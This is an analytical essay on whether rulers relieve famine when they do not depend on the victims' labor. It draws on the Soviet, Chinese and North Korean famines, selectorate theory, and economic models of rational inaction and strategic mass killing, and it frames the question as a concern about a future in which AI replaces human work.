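# Do rulers respond to suffering when they do not need the sufferers? Evidence from famines, and what it implies for AI

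## What is the question, and why look to famines for an answer?

A famine is a food crisis that causes mass death from starvation and the diseases that come with it. Famines killed about seventy million people in the twentieth century, roughly as many as the two world wars together, according to a survey cited in *Making Famine History* (Ó Gráda, 2007). More than 60 percent of those deaths came in economies where the state, not a market, distributed the food (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015, *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961*). In many famines the government could have kept people alive by sending them grain or by taking less grain away. Some governments did so and others did not, which raises the general question of whether a ruler who loses nothing when people die will still act to save them.

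Ó Gráda writes that "a shifting mix of solidarity and fear" has led ruling classes to accept some responsibility for the starving. Rulers can fear riots, losing office or losing revenue. Solidarity is whatever motive would remain if they had nothing to fear, and it is hard to judge how strong it is while both motives are present.

AI has increased interest in the question. Some writers fear that governments look after people largely because they need people's work and taxes, and will stop once machines do the work. No state has yet been in that position, so nobody can observe what its rulers would do. Famines provide older and less direct evidence.

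### Famine and relief

Famines differ from ordinary hunger in causing excess mortality, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years. Most victims of past famines died of infections rather than starvation, and historians count both as famine deaths. A famine can occur even if the total food supply has not fallen. Ravallion (1996), in *Famines and Economics*, defines famine by an unusual threat to life and to some people's food, and treats the state of the harvest as a separate question.

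Relief agencies now use numerical thresholds to identify famine. FEWS NET (2024), a famine early-warning service, lists the official ones: at least 20 percent of people in an area face an extreme lack of food, at least 30 percent of children under five are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from hunger or its consequences. At that rate, about 7 percent of the population would die in a year. Such figures rarely exist for older famines, so historians have to use national totals, which can hide how severe a famine was locally. China's famine of 1959-61 killed more people than any other in history, but on Ó Gráda's figures they were only about 2 percent of the country's population, compared with 12 percent in Ireland in the 1840s.

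Relief here means any act that brings food to the starving or leaves them with more of it. It includes soup kitchens and imported grain, but also taking less from farms. The Soviet famine of 1946-47 shows why this wide definition matters. The 1946 harvest was a sixth below the already low one of 1945, and the government probably could not have bought grain abroad because it was scarce worldwide. But according to the economist Michael Ellman, whose analysis Ó Gráda reports, the state could have prevented all or most of the 1.2 million deaths by halting exports and relaxing procurement, the compulsory delivery of grain by farms.

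In ordinary times it is hard to tell from a policy whether a government cares about people, since a clinic or a school also raises output. Famines offer clearer evidence because the ruler can often save lives by giving up a known quantity of grain, though the motive can still be mixed, since a farmer who survives will plant again. The size of the harvest failure alone does not determine whether there is a famine. Ravallion cites a comparison from Africa in 1983-84. Food output had fallen 11 percent in Ethiopia and 13 percent in Sudan from its level a few years before, and both had severe famines. Cape Verde and Zimbabwe lost around 40 percent of output but had no famine, and mortality there even declined.

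### Entitlement and economic leverage

People can starve even when there is food nearby. The economist Amartya Sen built his account of famine around this fact in *Poverty and Famines* (1981). He used the word "entitlement" for the food a person can lawfully get by growing it, buying it, earning it or being given it. Famine follows when many people's entitlements collapse, whatever the cause.

According to wages and prices that Sen collected, a farm laborer in the Birbhum district of Bengal earned 0.37 rupees a day in December 1941, enough to buy about two and a half kilograms of rice. By May 1943 the daily wage had risen to half a rupee, but the price of rice had risen more than fivefold, so a day's work bought only some 600 grams. That had to be shared among a whole family, and the laborer earned it only on days when there was work. Sen writes that in the Bengal famine of that year, people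 died in front of well-stocked shops protected by the state, because they had no legal claim to the food inside. Sen (1985) explains in *Food, Economics and Entitlements* that a peasant who owned his land was in a different position, because he owned what he grew and did not have to buy it.

Scholars still dispute whether Bengal was short of food in 1943. Sen calculated that supplies of rice and wheat were 11 percent higher than in 1941. Peter Bowbrick, his most persistent critic, rejected the calculation. In *FAD*, a review of their dispute, Elahi (2023) argues that Sen used "food availability decline" in inconsistent senses and notes that several scholars doubt his data. Ó Gráda also finds little evidence of famines without any food shortfall. The dispute matters less for a study of rulers than for the history of Bengal, because even in a real shortage somebody's rules determine who goes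 without. Sen's framework, as Ravallion points out, treats the food supply as one of several influences on entitlements.

In a command economy the ruler makes those rules directly. Sen remarks that under full central direction the state may simply assign each person a bundle of goods. China came close to this by the end of the 1950s. Meng and colleagues describe how the state banned private stores of grain, closed the markets, stopped peasants from moving away, and fed them in communal kitchens with whatever grain was left after procurement. Peasants no longer owned the grain they grew, so they had lost the protection that Sen's landowning peasant had.

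Economic leverage is the power people have over a ruler because the ruler loses output or revenue if they die, leave or stop work. Seen from the ruler's side, it is labor dependence, the extent to which the ruler's income and plans depend on people's work. Leverage differs from entitlement, and a person can have either one without the other. Sen observed that unemployment in Britain and America around 1980 was high enough that, without social security, it would have caused widespread starvation. The unemployed there contributed no work, but the law gave them a claim to food. Chinese farmers in 1959 did work that the whole economy depended on, but they had hardly any claim to food.

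### Four pressures, and what would show that they worked

Labor dependence is one pressure that might make a ruler provide relief. Elections are another, and Sen famously claimed that democracies do not have famines. A free press may embarrass a government into acting, or reveal what its own officials have concealed from it. The last pressure is elite defection, when officials, officers or party leaders withdraw their support from the ruler or the ruler's policy.

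To avoid crediting any of these pressures with too much, we count one as having worked only if a change in policy followed it and reached the people who were dying. The timing matters because famines also end on their own, when the harvest improves or the most vulnerable have already died, and a ruler who cuts procurement at that point may not be responding to pressure. The second condition matters because relief often goes to other people. During the Bengal famine, the authorities kept subsidized food flowing to Calcutta while the countryside starved. In China under the Kangxi emperor, who reigned from 1662 to 1722, relief most likely went to the richest provinces, according to research by Carol Shiue that Ó Gráda summarizes, even though the court appeared to respond to need by granting more to provinces with smaller grain stocks.

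Labor dependence would count as effective if rulers moved food to starving people because they needed their work, and did so while those people could still be saved. Evidence for elections would be relief that reached places whose voters could punish the government. The press is harder to test, because a minister who acts after a newspaper report may have been about to act anyway. The best evidence comes from cases where officials already knew of the deaths but acted only after publication. Evidence for elite defection would be a policy reversal that came after powerful people refused to go on, and that left more food in the villages. If relief arrived where all four pressures were weak, solidarity becomes a serious candidate, alongside religious duty, pride and foreign opinion.

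### What famines cannot settle

There are few cases, and the differences between them make it hard to isolate the effect of any one factor. The three main famines examined here all happened under one-party communist governments, without competitive elections or a free press. To study the effects of elections and a free press, we have to compare these countries with others that also differed in wealth, exposure to war and much else. The usual comparison is independent India, which had elections, a free press and an inherited system of famine relief, so the effects of the three are hard to separate.

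Comparisons within a single famine are cleaner because everyone has the same ruler. Rudnytskyi, Levchuk and colleagues (2015) estimate in *Demography of a man-made human catastrophe* that the famine of the early 1930s killed the equivalent of 16.5 percent of Ukraine's rural population and 4.0 percent of its urban population. This gap shows who was protected, but it does not by itself show why.

A harder problem is that a ruler who feeds people in time leaves historians little to study. The famines on record are mostly those in which every pressure on the ruler failed, so a list of them makes all the pressures look weaker than they are. Prevented famines are hard even to identify. After drought struck the Indian state of Bihar in 1966-67, official statistics showed very few extra deaths, and some observers took this as proof that India could now cope. The economist Jean Drèze found little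 evidence for that conclusion. Our World in Data's 2017 list of famines, since replaced with newer data, left out Bihar. It also left out a disaster database's entry of 1.5 million deaths in an Indian drought of 1965, for which it could find no corroboration. The 1972-73 drought in Maharashtra is not much clearer. Public works there employed up to five million people, and Drèze considered the famine averted, but the demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna calculated 130,000 excess deaths from the same poor registers.

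Governments also produce many of the figures, and they have reasons to keep them low. The governor of Bombay conceded 150,000 famine deaths for 1876-78, but a later official inquiry put the number at five million. Ravallion notes that surveys are rarely taken during famines and that national statistics are least reliable then.

Finally, preventing famine is a low standard. Sen distinguishes famine from regular hunger, which can persist for decades without a sudden rise in deaths. A ruler may prevent mass starvation but tolerate permanent malnutrition, so a good record on famine is evidence of little more than some concern for people's survival.

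### The three famines and the puzzle they present

The death tolls of the three main cases are all uncertain. For the Soviet famine, Ó Gráda reports estimates from archival research ranging from 4 million to 5–6 million, down from an older figure of 7 million. Ukrinform's news report *Holodomor killed 3 million Ukrainians in half a year* gives a higher estimate from demographers, 8.7 million, which also covers 1934. (Holodomor is the name for the famine among Ukrainians.) For China, estimates range from 15 million, the lowest Ó Gráda cites, to 45 million, the highest Meng and colleagues cite.

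The North Korean range is proportionally the widest, from the government's figure of 220,000 to a South Korean charity's 3.5 million. The charity extrapolated from interviews with refugees from the worst-hit areas, and Our World in Data reports a rough consensus that its figure is unreliable. A reconstruction from the 1993 and 2008 censuses gives 240,000 to 420,000.

| | Soviet Union | China | North Korea |
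|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1932-33, with some deaths in 1934 | 1959-61 | About 1995-99 |
| Estimated excess deaths | 4 to 8.7 million | 15 to 45 million | 220,000 to 3.5 million; census-based, 240,000 to 420,000 |
| Government | One-party communist state under Stalin | One-party communist state under Mao Zedong | One-party communist state under the Kim family |
| Share of people in farming | A large majority; in Ukraine about three-quarters of people were rural | About 80 percent | A minority; most people lived in towns |
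| Who controlled the food | The state, through procurement from farms and rations in towns | The state, through procurement and communal kitchens | The state, through rations, until supplies failed |

In the Soviet Union and China, the dead were mostly farmers. Of Ukraine's 3.9 million excess deaths, 3.6 million were rural, according to the Harvard Ukrainian Research Institute's *Rural Direct Famine Losses of Population per 1,000 by Raion in Ukraine*. North Korea was different because it was urban and industrial, though its factories had lost much of their fuel and trade by the time people began to starve.

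Lack of food does not explain this on its own. *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) finds that Ukraine produced enough food in 1932 to avoid famine there. Meng and colleagues calculate that even after procurement, rural China kept on average almost three times the food needed to prevent high mortality, though this food was very unevenly distributed.

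These people were also useful to their rulers. Both governments were trying to industrialize fast, and both took grain from the villages to feed the towns and to sell abroad, so they needed farmers alive to grow it. According to Meng and colleagues, Chinese officials in the late 1950s aimed to take as much grain as possible while leaving rural workers enough food to be productive. If a ruler's need for people's work were enough to keep them alive, Soviet and Chinese farmers should have been among the last to starve.

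## When does it pay a ruler to let people starve?

Stalin and Mao needed farmers, but not every farmer. Relief also takes resources, often from people other than those it saves. Political scientists and economists have built formal models around these two facts. The models assume a ruler who wants power and revenue and calculates how to keep them. They leave out ideology, error and ignorance, but they show when a ruler gains by helping and when by doing nothing.

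### Whom a ruler has to keep loyal

Selectorate theory starts from the fact that no ruler governs alone. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines the selectorate as everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition as the smallest set of those people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the coalition is roughly as many voters as it takes to win. A one-party state may have millions of party members, but its leader may depend on a few hundred officials, generals and police chiefs.

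The size of the coalition determines the cheapest way to keep it loyal. Suppose a ruler has $10 million to spend. One hundred officials would get $100,000 each, enough to make them want the ruler to stay. If the ruler had to split the money among five million voters, each would get only two dollars, so it would be better to buy something they can all use, such as clean water or a grain reserve. Rulers with small coalitions therefore tend to hand out private goods (money, houses, special shops), while rulers with large ones provide public goods. A large selectorate around a small coalition also makes the insiders more loyal, because they have a lot to lose if they defect to a challenger who could replace them with many other people.

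Famine relief for a whole province is close to a public good, and starving farmers are rarely in a small coalition. So the theory implies that a ruler who depends on one will neglect them even without hostility towards them. They may still revolt, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith added that threat to the theory in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*. In their model, a ruler can appease potential rebels with more public goods, or suppress freedoms such as assembly and information that would help them organize. The choice depends partly on where the government's revenue comes from.

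Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that the original theory's statistical tests suffer from omitted variable bias, meaning that effects attributed to the size of the coalition may be caused by something the analysis left out. They dispute the claim that coalition size accounts for most of the effects of democracy. The weaker claim, that leaders look after the people who can remove them, does not depend on those tests.

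### Why inaction can be rational in any regime

*Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* (Plümper and Neumayer 2007; journal version 2009) applies this reasoning to famine. Its model has a government, an elite and a wider population. A famine hits only part of the country. Members of the elite seldom starve, but some own farms, shops or factories in the stricken region and lose money. The government wants as much political support as it can get, and it can either make targeted transfers to selected people or provide relief that reaches everybody in need.

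Either kind of help hurts somebody else. If the government buys grain at home, food prices rise for consumers in the regions that still have enough. Farmers lose if it confiscates their grain or opens a protected market to imports. Foreign grain, cash payments and public works require taxes or debt. Acting loses a government some support among the people it hurts, while doing nothing loses it the support of the victims and of others who care about them or fear they will be next. A government will rationally stay inactive if acting would lose it more support than inaction.

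None of this depends on the type of regime. Plümper and Neumayer suggest that total inaction may be less common in autocracies than in democracies, because an autocrat can compensate affected members of the elite at the expense of people outside it, but this does nothing for the starving. A democratic government has too many affected supporters to compensate individually, so if it acts at all, it tends to help everyone in the region. The model therefore predicts fewer deaths in democracies, though not zero.

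A government has more reason to relieve a famine when it affects a larger share of the population. It loses little support by ignoring 2 percent of its people, especially if they live in one region and do not decide national elections, but far more by ignoring 30 percent, both among the victims and among everyone alarmed by their deaths. Relief also becomes harder as the number in need grows, so a government may be more willing to act and still save a smaller proportion of them. Civil war can reverse the incentive. If the famine is in the rebels' region, the government has little support to gain there, and its own supporters may approve of its inaction.

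Foreign food aid removes much of the conflict, at least in the short run, because the government can feed the hungry without taking anything from the rest. Plümper and Neumayer's example is the Bihar drought of 1966-67. India's central government at first refused to accept how serious the crisis was, and the state government would not declare a famine before an election, which it lost. About 2.5 million tons of grain arrived, half of what the state had asked for, and most of it came from the United States rather than from other parts of India. Aid helps the starving less if the government has no political reason to pass it on. An autocrat may give it to officials and soldiers, obstruct foreign monitors, or never ask for it, since the elite can eat without it.

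### What happened in 130 countries

Plümper and Neumayer tested the model on 130 developing countries between 1972 and 2000. Among about 2,400 country-years (one country in one year), they found 35 with recorded famine deaths. Twenty-three of these famines killed fewer than 1,000 people, and only five killed 100,000 or more. Nine happened in democracies and killed about 43,000 people on average, while 26 happened in autocracies and killed about 82,000 on average.

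Those averages depend on very few events. The 1974 famine in Bangladesh accounts for 1.5 million of the deaths under autocracy. The average for the other 25 is about 25,000, which is below the democratic figure. The democratic average comes mostly from Sudan in 1988, where an estimated 250,000 people died under an elected government during a civil war.

The statistical analysis takes account of more than the averages do. It has two parts, one for whether a country is so well watered that it would never have famine deaths, and one for how many people die in the others. The second part controls for civil war, income, population and population density. The main estimates are these:

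| Variable | Coefficient (standard error) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Political rights, on a scale of 1 to 7 | −0.768 (0.249) | Each extra point goes with about 54 percent fewer expected deaths |
| Polity score, a second measure of democracy, from −10 to 10 | −0.153 (0.075) | Each extra point goes with about 14 percent fewer |
| Food aid × share of people affected, in democracies | −0.194 (0.050) | Aid goes with fewer deaths, and more so when a larger share is affected |
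| Food aid × share of people affected, in autocracies | −0.047 (0.010) | The same effect, at about a quarter of the strength |

The last two rows matter most for the theory. These coefficients imply that in a famine affecting 16 percent of the population, 100,000 tons of food aid would cut expected deaths by about 95 percent in a democracy but only by about half in an autocracy. The result for political rights is fairly strong, but the Polity result is weaker and loses statistical significance in a simpler version of the analysis.

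Famine death tolls are unreliable, so Plümper and Neumayer re-estimated the model 1,000 times, adding random errors to the tolls. The coefficient for political rights stayed between −0.89 and −0.64. This is only partly reassuring, because each run changed about 15 percent of the tolls, and by no more than half, while Plümper and Neumayer cite estimates for North Korea that differ by a factor of almost six. North Korea is missing from the sample for lack of data, and the Soviet and Chinese famines happened before the period it covers. The analysis also measures deaths rather than governments' decisions. Its results fit the idea that governments weigh support gained against support lost, but they would fit equally well if democracies simply had more honest officials handing out the food.

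### When people cost a ruler more than they bring in

In Plümper and Neumayer's model, starving people matter to the government as a source of political support but have no economic value to it, so the model cannot show what happens when that value falls. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) makes economic value central. It examines when a group in power gains by killing members of another group, and predicts more killing where income from natural resources is large and labor productivity is low.

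In the 2010 version of their paper, Esteban and colleagues model two groups that may fight over the government. The winner then controls all public revenue, which comes from taxes on people's work and from resources such as oil that the government can sell without much labor. The threat of another rebellion, democratic rules or foreign pressure forces it to give the losers some minimum, which is a fraction of what they would get if the winner divided revenue equally per head. Each death among the losers therefore reduces their claim on public revenue but also removes a taxpayer.

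Let *N* be the population before any killing, *R* the size of the ruling group, *M* the number it has killed, *E* the resource income and *T* the tax that each person pays. Let *s* be the fraction of an equal share that the losers must receive. The ruling group's gain from one more death is then

*s R E* / (*N* − *M*)² − (1 − *s*) *T*

The first term is the ruling group's gain from sharing resource income among fewer people. The second is its net loss of tax. Without resource income, the first term is zero and the group never profits from killing. When productivity is low, *T* is small, so the loss is smaller. The first term also grows as *M* rises, and each killing makes the next more profitable. The group therefore kills either nobody or as many people as it can without provoking foreign intervention.

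Suppose a country has 600 people in the ruling group and 400 outside it, each paying one coin in tax, and the outsiders have a right to 70 percent of an equal share of revenue. Without oil, revenue is 1,000 coins and the ruling group keeps 720. If it killed all the outsiders, it would have only 600. With another 1,000 coins from oil, the ruling group keeps 1,440 if the outsiders live and 1,600 if they die. In general, killing can pay only if taxes make up a smaller fraction of revenue than *s*, which here is 70 percent.

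The model also implies that giving outsiders a claim on the money can give the ruling group a motive to kill them. If the ruling group in this example owed the outsiders nothing, it would keep all 2,000 coins while they lived, and killing them would cost it 400. Esteban and colleagues conclude that foreign pressure on a bad regime to treat a minority more fairly can make massacre more attractive to the regime, unless the same foreigners are ready to prevent the killing.

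The 2015 paper compares both countries and ethnic groups. In both comparisons, oil, gas and diamonds are associated with more mass killing. The group-level data also show which groups become victims, which national averages hide. In the 2010 version, autocracy stopped being a significant predictor once Esteban and colleagues accounted for the tendency of killings to persist from year to year and for differences between countries that earlier studies had left out.

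Other facts fit the model without testing it. Between 1960 and 2000, 50 of 152 civil wars included mass killings, compared with none of 23 wars between states, where the enemy has no claim on the victor's budget. But Esteban and colleagues write that such facts inspired the model, so we should expect it to match them. Some researchers have found fewer mass killings in richer countries, while others have found the greatest risk at middling incomes. Countries with oil also differ from their neighbors in their wars and institutions, and we cannot infer a ruler's reasoning from a correlation between oil and killing.

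Part of this applies to letting people die as well as to killing them. A ruler loses the same taxes whether a farmer is shot or starves, and loses less if the farmer produced little. A ruler with oil revenue depends less on those taxes in either case.

A ruler gains from letting people starve in a different way than from killing them. Feeding the starving uses food now, while the taxes they would pay come later, so a ruler may profit from letting them starve even without resource income, a case in which the model implies that killing them would not be profitable. Neglect also needs no death squads and is less likely to bring foreign troops. The prediction that a ruler kills either nobody or as many people as possible does not apply to famine, because it comes from the model's rule for dividing revenue, and a ruler can choose to relieve only half a district.

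Esteban and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that output is proportional to population, so each worker's death reduces output by the same amount. This matters a great deal for famine, because on a farm with limited land, losing a few workers may hardly reduce the harvest.

### The price Stalin put on a life

If rulers make such trades, their decisions should show how much they value a life. Economists measure the "value of a statistical life" by what people will pay for small reductions in the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $50 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $500,000 to prevent one expected death. In *The Value of a Statistical Life in a Dictatorship*, Castañeda Dower, Markevich and Weber (2021) tried to estimate the equivalent figure for Stalin from the Great Terror of 1937-38. During the Terror, the police arrested about one and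 a half million people on political grounds and executed some 700,000.

*Stalin and the value of a statistical death* (2018), a blog post that quotes the paper at length, explains the method. Castañeda Dower and his co-authors assume that Stalin weighed the security of his regime in each region against the output he lost with each victim. They studied Soviet citizens of Polish and German descent, the only minorities with usable data. Stalin expected war with Poland and Germany, so these people would have looked more dangerous to him near the border than in the interior. The difference in the number of victims between border and interior regions indicates how much output he would give up for a given gain in security.

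In the 2018 version of their paper, Castañeda Dower and colleagues estimate the value of a statistical life under Stalin at $43,151 in 1990 dollars. That is about 6 percent of the estimate for the United States in the 1940s and 29 percent of the estimate for modern India. Part of the gap with the United States reflects income, since people in poorer countries can pay less for safety, but democracies at a similar level of development also had substantially higher values.

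The figure is much less certain than its five digits suggest. It stays about the same when the researchers vary their calculations, but every variant assumes that Stalin was trading output against security. If he killed from hatred, or if local police chiefs added victims to please him, no price can be calculated from the number of dead. *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2007) uses secret-police archives to model the terror differently, as an attempt to reduce the population until those who remained were no threat to the regime. Poles and Germans were suspected minorities in 1937, so their treatment may be weak evidence of how Stalin valued a Russian or Ukrainian farmer.

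The famine itself is a reason to treat the $43,151 estimate with caution. A year's grain for one person costs a tiny fraction of that amount, so a ruler who valued each peasant that highly, and who saw no disadvantage to relief beyond the price of the grain, would have fed them. Stalin's government was exporting grain while they starved. Either it valued them at far less, or it believed that relief had disadvantages much greater than the price of the grain. The estimate also cannot show whether Stalin cared about anyone, because it assumes that the only loss that mattered to him was lost output.

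### A worked example

A single inequality brings these considerations together. A ruler who calculates in this way will relieve a person if

*v* + *pL* + *e* > *c*

Here *v* is the output the ruler loses if the person dies, *p* is the added risk of losing power because of that death, and *L* is what power is worth to the ruler. *e* is the ruler's own concern for the person, measured by what the ruler would give up to save a life with nothing to gain. *c* is what the ruler gives up to provide relief, including any support lost among the people who pay for it.

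In this invented example, a district has 1,000 workers, but 800 are enough to farm all its land. Those 800 deliver 80,000 sacks of grain to the ruler, and the other 200 add nothing. The average value of a worker is therefore 80 sacks. The marginal value, meaning what the ruler would lose if one more worker died, is zero while more than 800 are alive and 100 sacks once only 800 are left.

The harvest fails, and keeping each person alive takes 10 sacks. Each death raises the ruler's chance of falling by 1 in 100,000. Power is worth 200,000 sacks to the ruler, so *pL* is 2. The ruler's concern, *e*, is worth 3 sacks per person.

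| Case | *v* | *pL* | *e* | Total | *c* | Does the ruler provide relief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 800 workers the land needs | 100 | 2 | 3 | 105 | 10 | Yes |
| One of the 200 extra workers | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | No |
| An extra worker whose death is four times as dangerous to the ruler | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 | 10 | Yes |
| An extra worker, with foreign donors paying 6 of the 10 sacks | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | Yes |

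So the ruler lets 200 people die in a district whose work is worth eight times the cost of feeding everyone in it. The workers may all be equally skilled and hard-working, but the ruler needs only 800 of them, and any 800 will do. Once 800 are fed, the work of one more is worth nothing to the ruler.

This result depends on the ruler's ability to choose whom to feed. If relief had to go to the whole district or to nobody, the ruler would feed all 1,000, because relief would take 10,000 sacks and withholding it would lose 80,000 sacks of deliveries. The extra workers would survive because the ruler could not separate them from the rest. Ration cards, workplace canteens and controls on movement make it easier to separate them.

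The calculation also assumes that the ruler knows how many workers the land needs and how much grain the farmers have. A ruler who believes the land needs only 600 workers, when it needs 800, will let 400 people die and be 200 workers short at the next harvest. A ruler who thinks the farmers are hiding grain may see no need for relief.

Now suppose the ruler no longer needs anyone's work, so *v* is zero for all 1,000. The ruler then relieves people only if *pL* + *e* exceeds *c*. With the other numbers unchanged, that sum is 5 and the cost is 10, so the ruler relieves nobody.

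The other numbers may change too. Suppose the ruler's new source of income is five times as large as the old one, and both the worth of power and the amount the ruler would give to save a life rise in proportion. Then *pL* is 10 and *e* is 15, and the ruler feeds everyone although none of them produces anything. But the worth of power matters only if the deaths threaten it. People who could once strike or withhold grain may no longer be able to when they lose their work, and *p* may fall towards zero. The richer ruler would still feed them, because *e* alone, at 15, exceeds 10. A ruler who would still give only 3 sacks to save a life would let all 1,000 die, however rich that ruler had become.

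## Why did the Soviet state starve the peasants who grew its grain?

Farming produced nearly half of Soviet national income in 1928, so the government had much to lose if the peasants died. Yet in 1932-33 it took grain from people who were already starving and punished villages that failed to deliver more.

### From collectivization to famine

For most of the 1920s the state bought grain from peasants on a market. In 1927 it raised its spending on industry. Peasants would not sell at the prices it offered, so from January 1928 the state took grain by force. *The Years of Hunger* (Davies and Wheatcroft, 2004) reports that the state collected 11 million tons after the 1927 harvest and 16 million after the smaller harvest of 1929.

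In late 1929 Stalin began forcing peasants onto collective farms, which took over their land, animals and tools. This made grain easier to take. Naumenko points out in *Stalin's Famine* that it is simpler to search one farm granary than a hundred households, and that the state could now take everything above subsistence. By the summer of 1932 almost 70 percent of rural households in Ukraine lived on collective farms.

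Collectivization also damaged farming. The government exiled about two million people it called "kulaks", or rich peasants, and many of these exiles were the better farmers. Other peasants slaughtered or neglected the animals they had lost to the collective farms. Between 1929 and 1932 the number of horses, which pulled the plows, fell by 42 percent. Officials extended the sown area without letting the land rest, which exhausted the soil. Peasants who expected the state to take the harvest had little reason to work hard for it. But the weather was good in 1930 and so was the harvest, which convinced the leadership that the new system worked.

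The harvest of 1931 was poor, but the state took slightly more grain than the year before. Hungry peasants ate their seed, which left less to sow in 1932. By April the death rate in rural Ukraine was above normal. In June two Ukrainian leaders, Vlas Chubar and Hryhorii Petrovsky, wrote to Moscow. Petrovsky had seen famine in the villages and asked for 33,000 tons of grain. Stalin's deputy Lazar Kaganovich complained to Stalin that Petrovsky was using his letter to justify in advance a refusal to deliver grain. Stalin wanted Chubar removed. In August, after party committees in about fifty Ukrainian districts had spoken out against their quotas, Stalin warned Kaganovich that "we may lose Ukraine".

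The 1932 harvest was even worse. Under pressure from regional officials and peasants, the leadership cut the procurement plan by about 4 million tons between August 1932 and January 1933, but it enforced the rest brutally. A decree of August 7 prescribed death for stealing grain from collective farms, though a secret instruction in September reduced the penalty to ten years for most ordinary peasants. In October Stalin sent Vyacheslav Molotov, the head of the government, to Ukraine and Kaganovich to the North Caucasus. By late November, Ukrainian courts had passed more than 34,000 sentences for stealing grain or failing to deliver it, including 480 death sentences.

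The authorities also punished whole communities. They cut off all supplies of goods to 88 of Ukraine's 385 districts. They could fine villages that missed their quotas by taking other food, so a village with no grain left could lose whatever else it had to eat. Werth (2016), in *Food Shortages, Hunger, and Famines in the USSR, 1928-33*, describes how house-to-house searches for hidden grain became confiscations of everything edible.

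On January 22, 1933, Moscow forbade peasants to leave Ukraine and the North Caucasus. People in a famine often survive by walking to a place that has food, and the order forbade them to do so. The Soviet press denied that there was a famine, so the government could not appeal for foreign aid as it had in 1921. It later lent some grain back to the villages, but far too little. In June 1933 the registered death rate in rural Ukraine was thirteen times its normal level. The harvest that summer was much better, and by 1934 death rates were back to normal in most places.

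Kazakhstan's famine began earlier, in the autumn of 1931. The government had chosen the Kazakh herders as the main suppliers of meat to Soviet towns, and its demands destroyed the herds they lived on. Werth puts the loss at 33 to 38 percent of the Kazakh herders, a higher proportion than in any other group. He considers the famine a direct but unplanned result of policy.

### Was there enough grain?

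Soviet officials exaggerated the harvests of these years, so historians have to reconstruct them. Markevich and colleagues used a once-secret planning report that gave procurement as a share of the harvest. The state had weighed the grain it collected, so dividing that amount by the share gives the harvest. The results for Ukraine are these:

| Harvest year | Harvest (million tons) | Procurement (million tons) | Share taken | Retention per rural person per day |
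|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 23.2 | 7.7 | 33% | 1.69 kg |
| 1931 | 16.8 | 7.3 | 43% | 1.04 kg |
| 1932 | 9.1 | 4.2 | 46% | 0.54 kg |
| 1933 | 16.3 | 6.1 | 37% | 1.12 kg |

In 1932, state procurement left Ukraine's 24.8 million rural people with 4.9 million tons of grain, or about half a kilogram each per day. By official Soviet guidelines, they needed 0.778 kg. If the state had taken nothing, they would have had 1.01 kg. Sharing that grain with Ukraine's towns would still have left 0.79 kg for everyone in the republic. The other republics harvested 48 million tons, about 1 kg per person per day, so they did not need Ukraine's grain to avoid famine.

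By these figures, rural Ukraine was short about 2.2 million tons of grain over the year, roughly half of what the state took from it. The Soviet Union exported 1.6 million tons from the 1932 harvest.

Ordinary losses in storage and transport, which Markevich and colleagues put at around 5 percent, would erase the margin between 0.79 and 0.778 kg. The figures also include seed and animal feed, but a village that eats all its seed cannot plant its next crop. On the other hand, people need 0.778 kg to do farm work and can survive on less, and the calculation leaves out the potatoes and milk that peasants also had. It is therefore strong evidence that most of the deaths were avoidable, but weaker evidence that everyone could have eaten normally.

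Davies and Wheatcroft argue instead that there was an absolute shortage of grain. They put the Soviet harvest of 1932 at 55 to 60 million tons, close to the 57 million that the figures of Markevich and colleagues add up to. The two accounts differ mainly because Davies and Wheatcroft also allow for the country's other needs, including 10 to 12 million tons for animals. A shortage on that scale meant hunger, but it did not determine who would go hungry or how badly. Naumenko notes that the 1936 harvest was about as small as the 1932 harvest, and no mass starvation followed it.

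### Why did so many Ukrainians die?

If the poor harvest had caused the deaths directly, more people should have died in places that produced less grain. Markevich and colleagues tested this with death rates for 19 provinces of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus between the two world wars, counting Ukraine as a single province. In words, their equation is

death rate in the following year = *b* × (Ukrainian share of the rural population, in the famine year) + *g* × (grain per person, in the famine year) + other factors + a constant for each province + a constant for each year

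The province constants account for lasting differences between provinces, such as one always being less healthy, and the year constants account for anything that affected every province at once. The other factors include how urban a province was. A positive *b* would mean that provinces with more Ukrainians had more famine deaths than others with the same harvest. A negative *g* would mean that provinces with more grain had fewer deaths.

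They estimate *b* at 0.051 (standard error 0.006), which means an all-Ukrainian province would have had 51 more deaths per 1,000 people in 1933 than a province with no Ukrainians and the same harvest. In normal years, the average death rate from all causes was 21 per 1,000. The estimate of *g* is close to zero, so provinces that grew more grain were no safer.

Several checks make it less likely that the pattern is an accident of geography. In the 1892 famine, under the tsars, provinces with more Ukrainians did not have more deaths. Other ethnic minorities did not die at higher rates than Russians in 1933. The pattern also holds outside Ukraine and between districts of the same province.

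To measure how much this mattered, they set *b* to zero, which assumes that Ukrainians died at the same rate as everyone else. Predicted famine deaths then fall by 77 percent in the three republics together and by 92 percent in Ukraine, from 1.51 million to 0.12 million. The 1.51 million is well under half of the 3.9 million excess deaths that demographers estimate for Ukraine, probably because the regression relies on registered deaths. Davies and Wheatcroft quote police reports that some villages had stopped registering the dead.

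The 92 percent also includes every cause that raised deaths in Ukrainian areas that year, whether or not officials intended it. A narrower estimate counts only the effect of grain procurement, so it is more closely tied to something the government is known to have done. The state took a share of the harvest 18 percentage points higher from an all-Ukrainian province than from one with no Ukrainians. According to Markevich and colleagues, this difference accounts for 57 percent of famine deaths in Ukraine.

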